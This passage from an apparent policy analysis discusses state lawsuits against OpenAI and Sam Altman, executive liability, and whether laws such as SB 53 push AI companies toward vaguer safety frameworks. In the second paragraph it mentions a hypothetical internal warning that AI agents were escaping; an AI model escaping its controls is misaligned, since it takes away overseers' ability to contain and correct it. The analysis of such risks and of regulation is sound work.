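Florida has made the clearest attempt to hold a chief executive personally responsible. On June 1, 2026, the state sued Sam Altman and five OpenAI companies, mostly over harm that ChatGPT allegedly did to its users, and sought penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). The suit has ten counts, including one for fraudulent misrepresentation, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. The Florida Attorney General's Office accuses Altman of "reckless and willful" conduct.

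Bonta was more cautious, naming only the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group and 100 unnamed "Does", the standard California placeholders for defendants a plaintiff may add later. To add Altman for deception, Bonta would probably want evidence of what Altman knew when OpenAI gave its assurances. An internal warning that agents were escaping, sent to Altman before one of those assurances, would be far more damaging than a later change of mind. The FTC reportedly plans to make top executives testify, which could produce such evidence.

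Even a successful suit may cost an executive little, because companies and their insurers commonly pay for executives' legal defence, and often for settlements, unless the executive acted dishonestly. Having to answer questions under oath may deter executives more than the financial risk does.

### Do legal duties make companies promise less?

A law that punishes companies for breaking their own rules gives them a reason to write weaker or vaguer ones, because the company that makes the most precise promises takes on the most legal risk.

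Some evidence fits this argument. xAI dropped its numerical limits six months after SB 53 took effect. Anthropic wrote a separate framework for SB 53 and dropped its pause commitment less than two months after the law took effect. But neither company is known to have given legal risk as its reason, and fear of SB 53 is a poor explanation for Anthropic's change because the pause commitment was in its voluntary policy. xAI had already broken its limit once, so it may have wanted to avoid embarrassment as much as a penalty.

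However, Meta published a more detailed framework as legal deadlines approached, and SB 53 requires a framework even from companies that would rather not have one. Such laws most likely improve the weakest frameworks while making the strongest ones less specific. A better test would compare each company's frameworks before and after its legal duties began, and count the promises an outsider could check.

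Legislators could reduce the incentive to be vague by setting minimum standards, as the EU has begun to do. California could also bar a company from applying a weaker framework to any model it has already begun to test. Under such a ban, management in the pathogen example could still have rewritten the rule on March 5 but would have had to hold back that model for three months.
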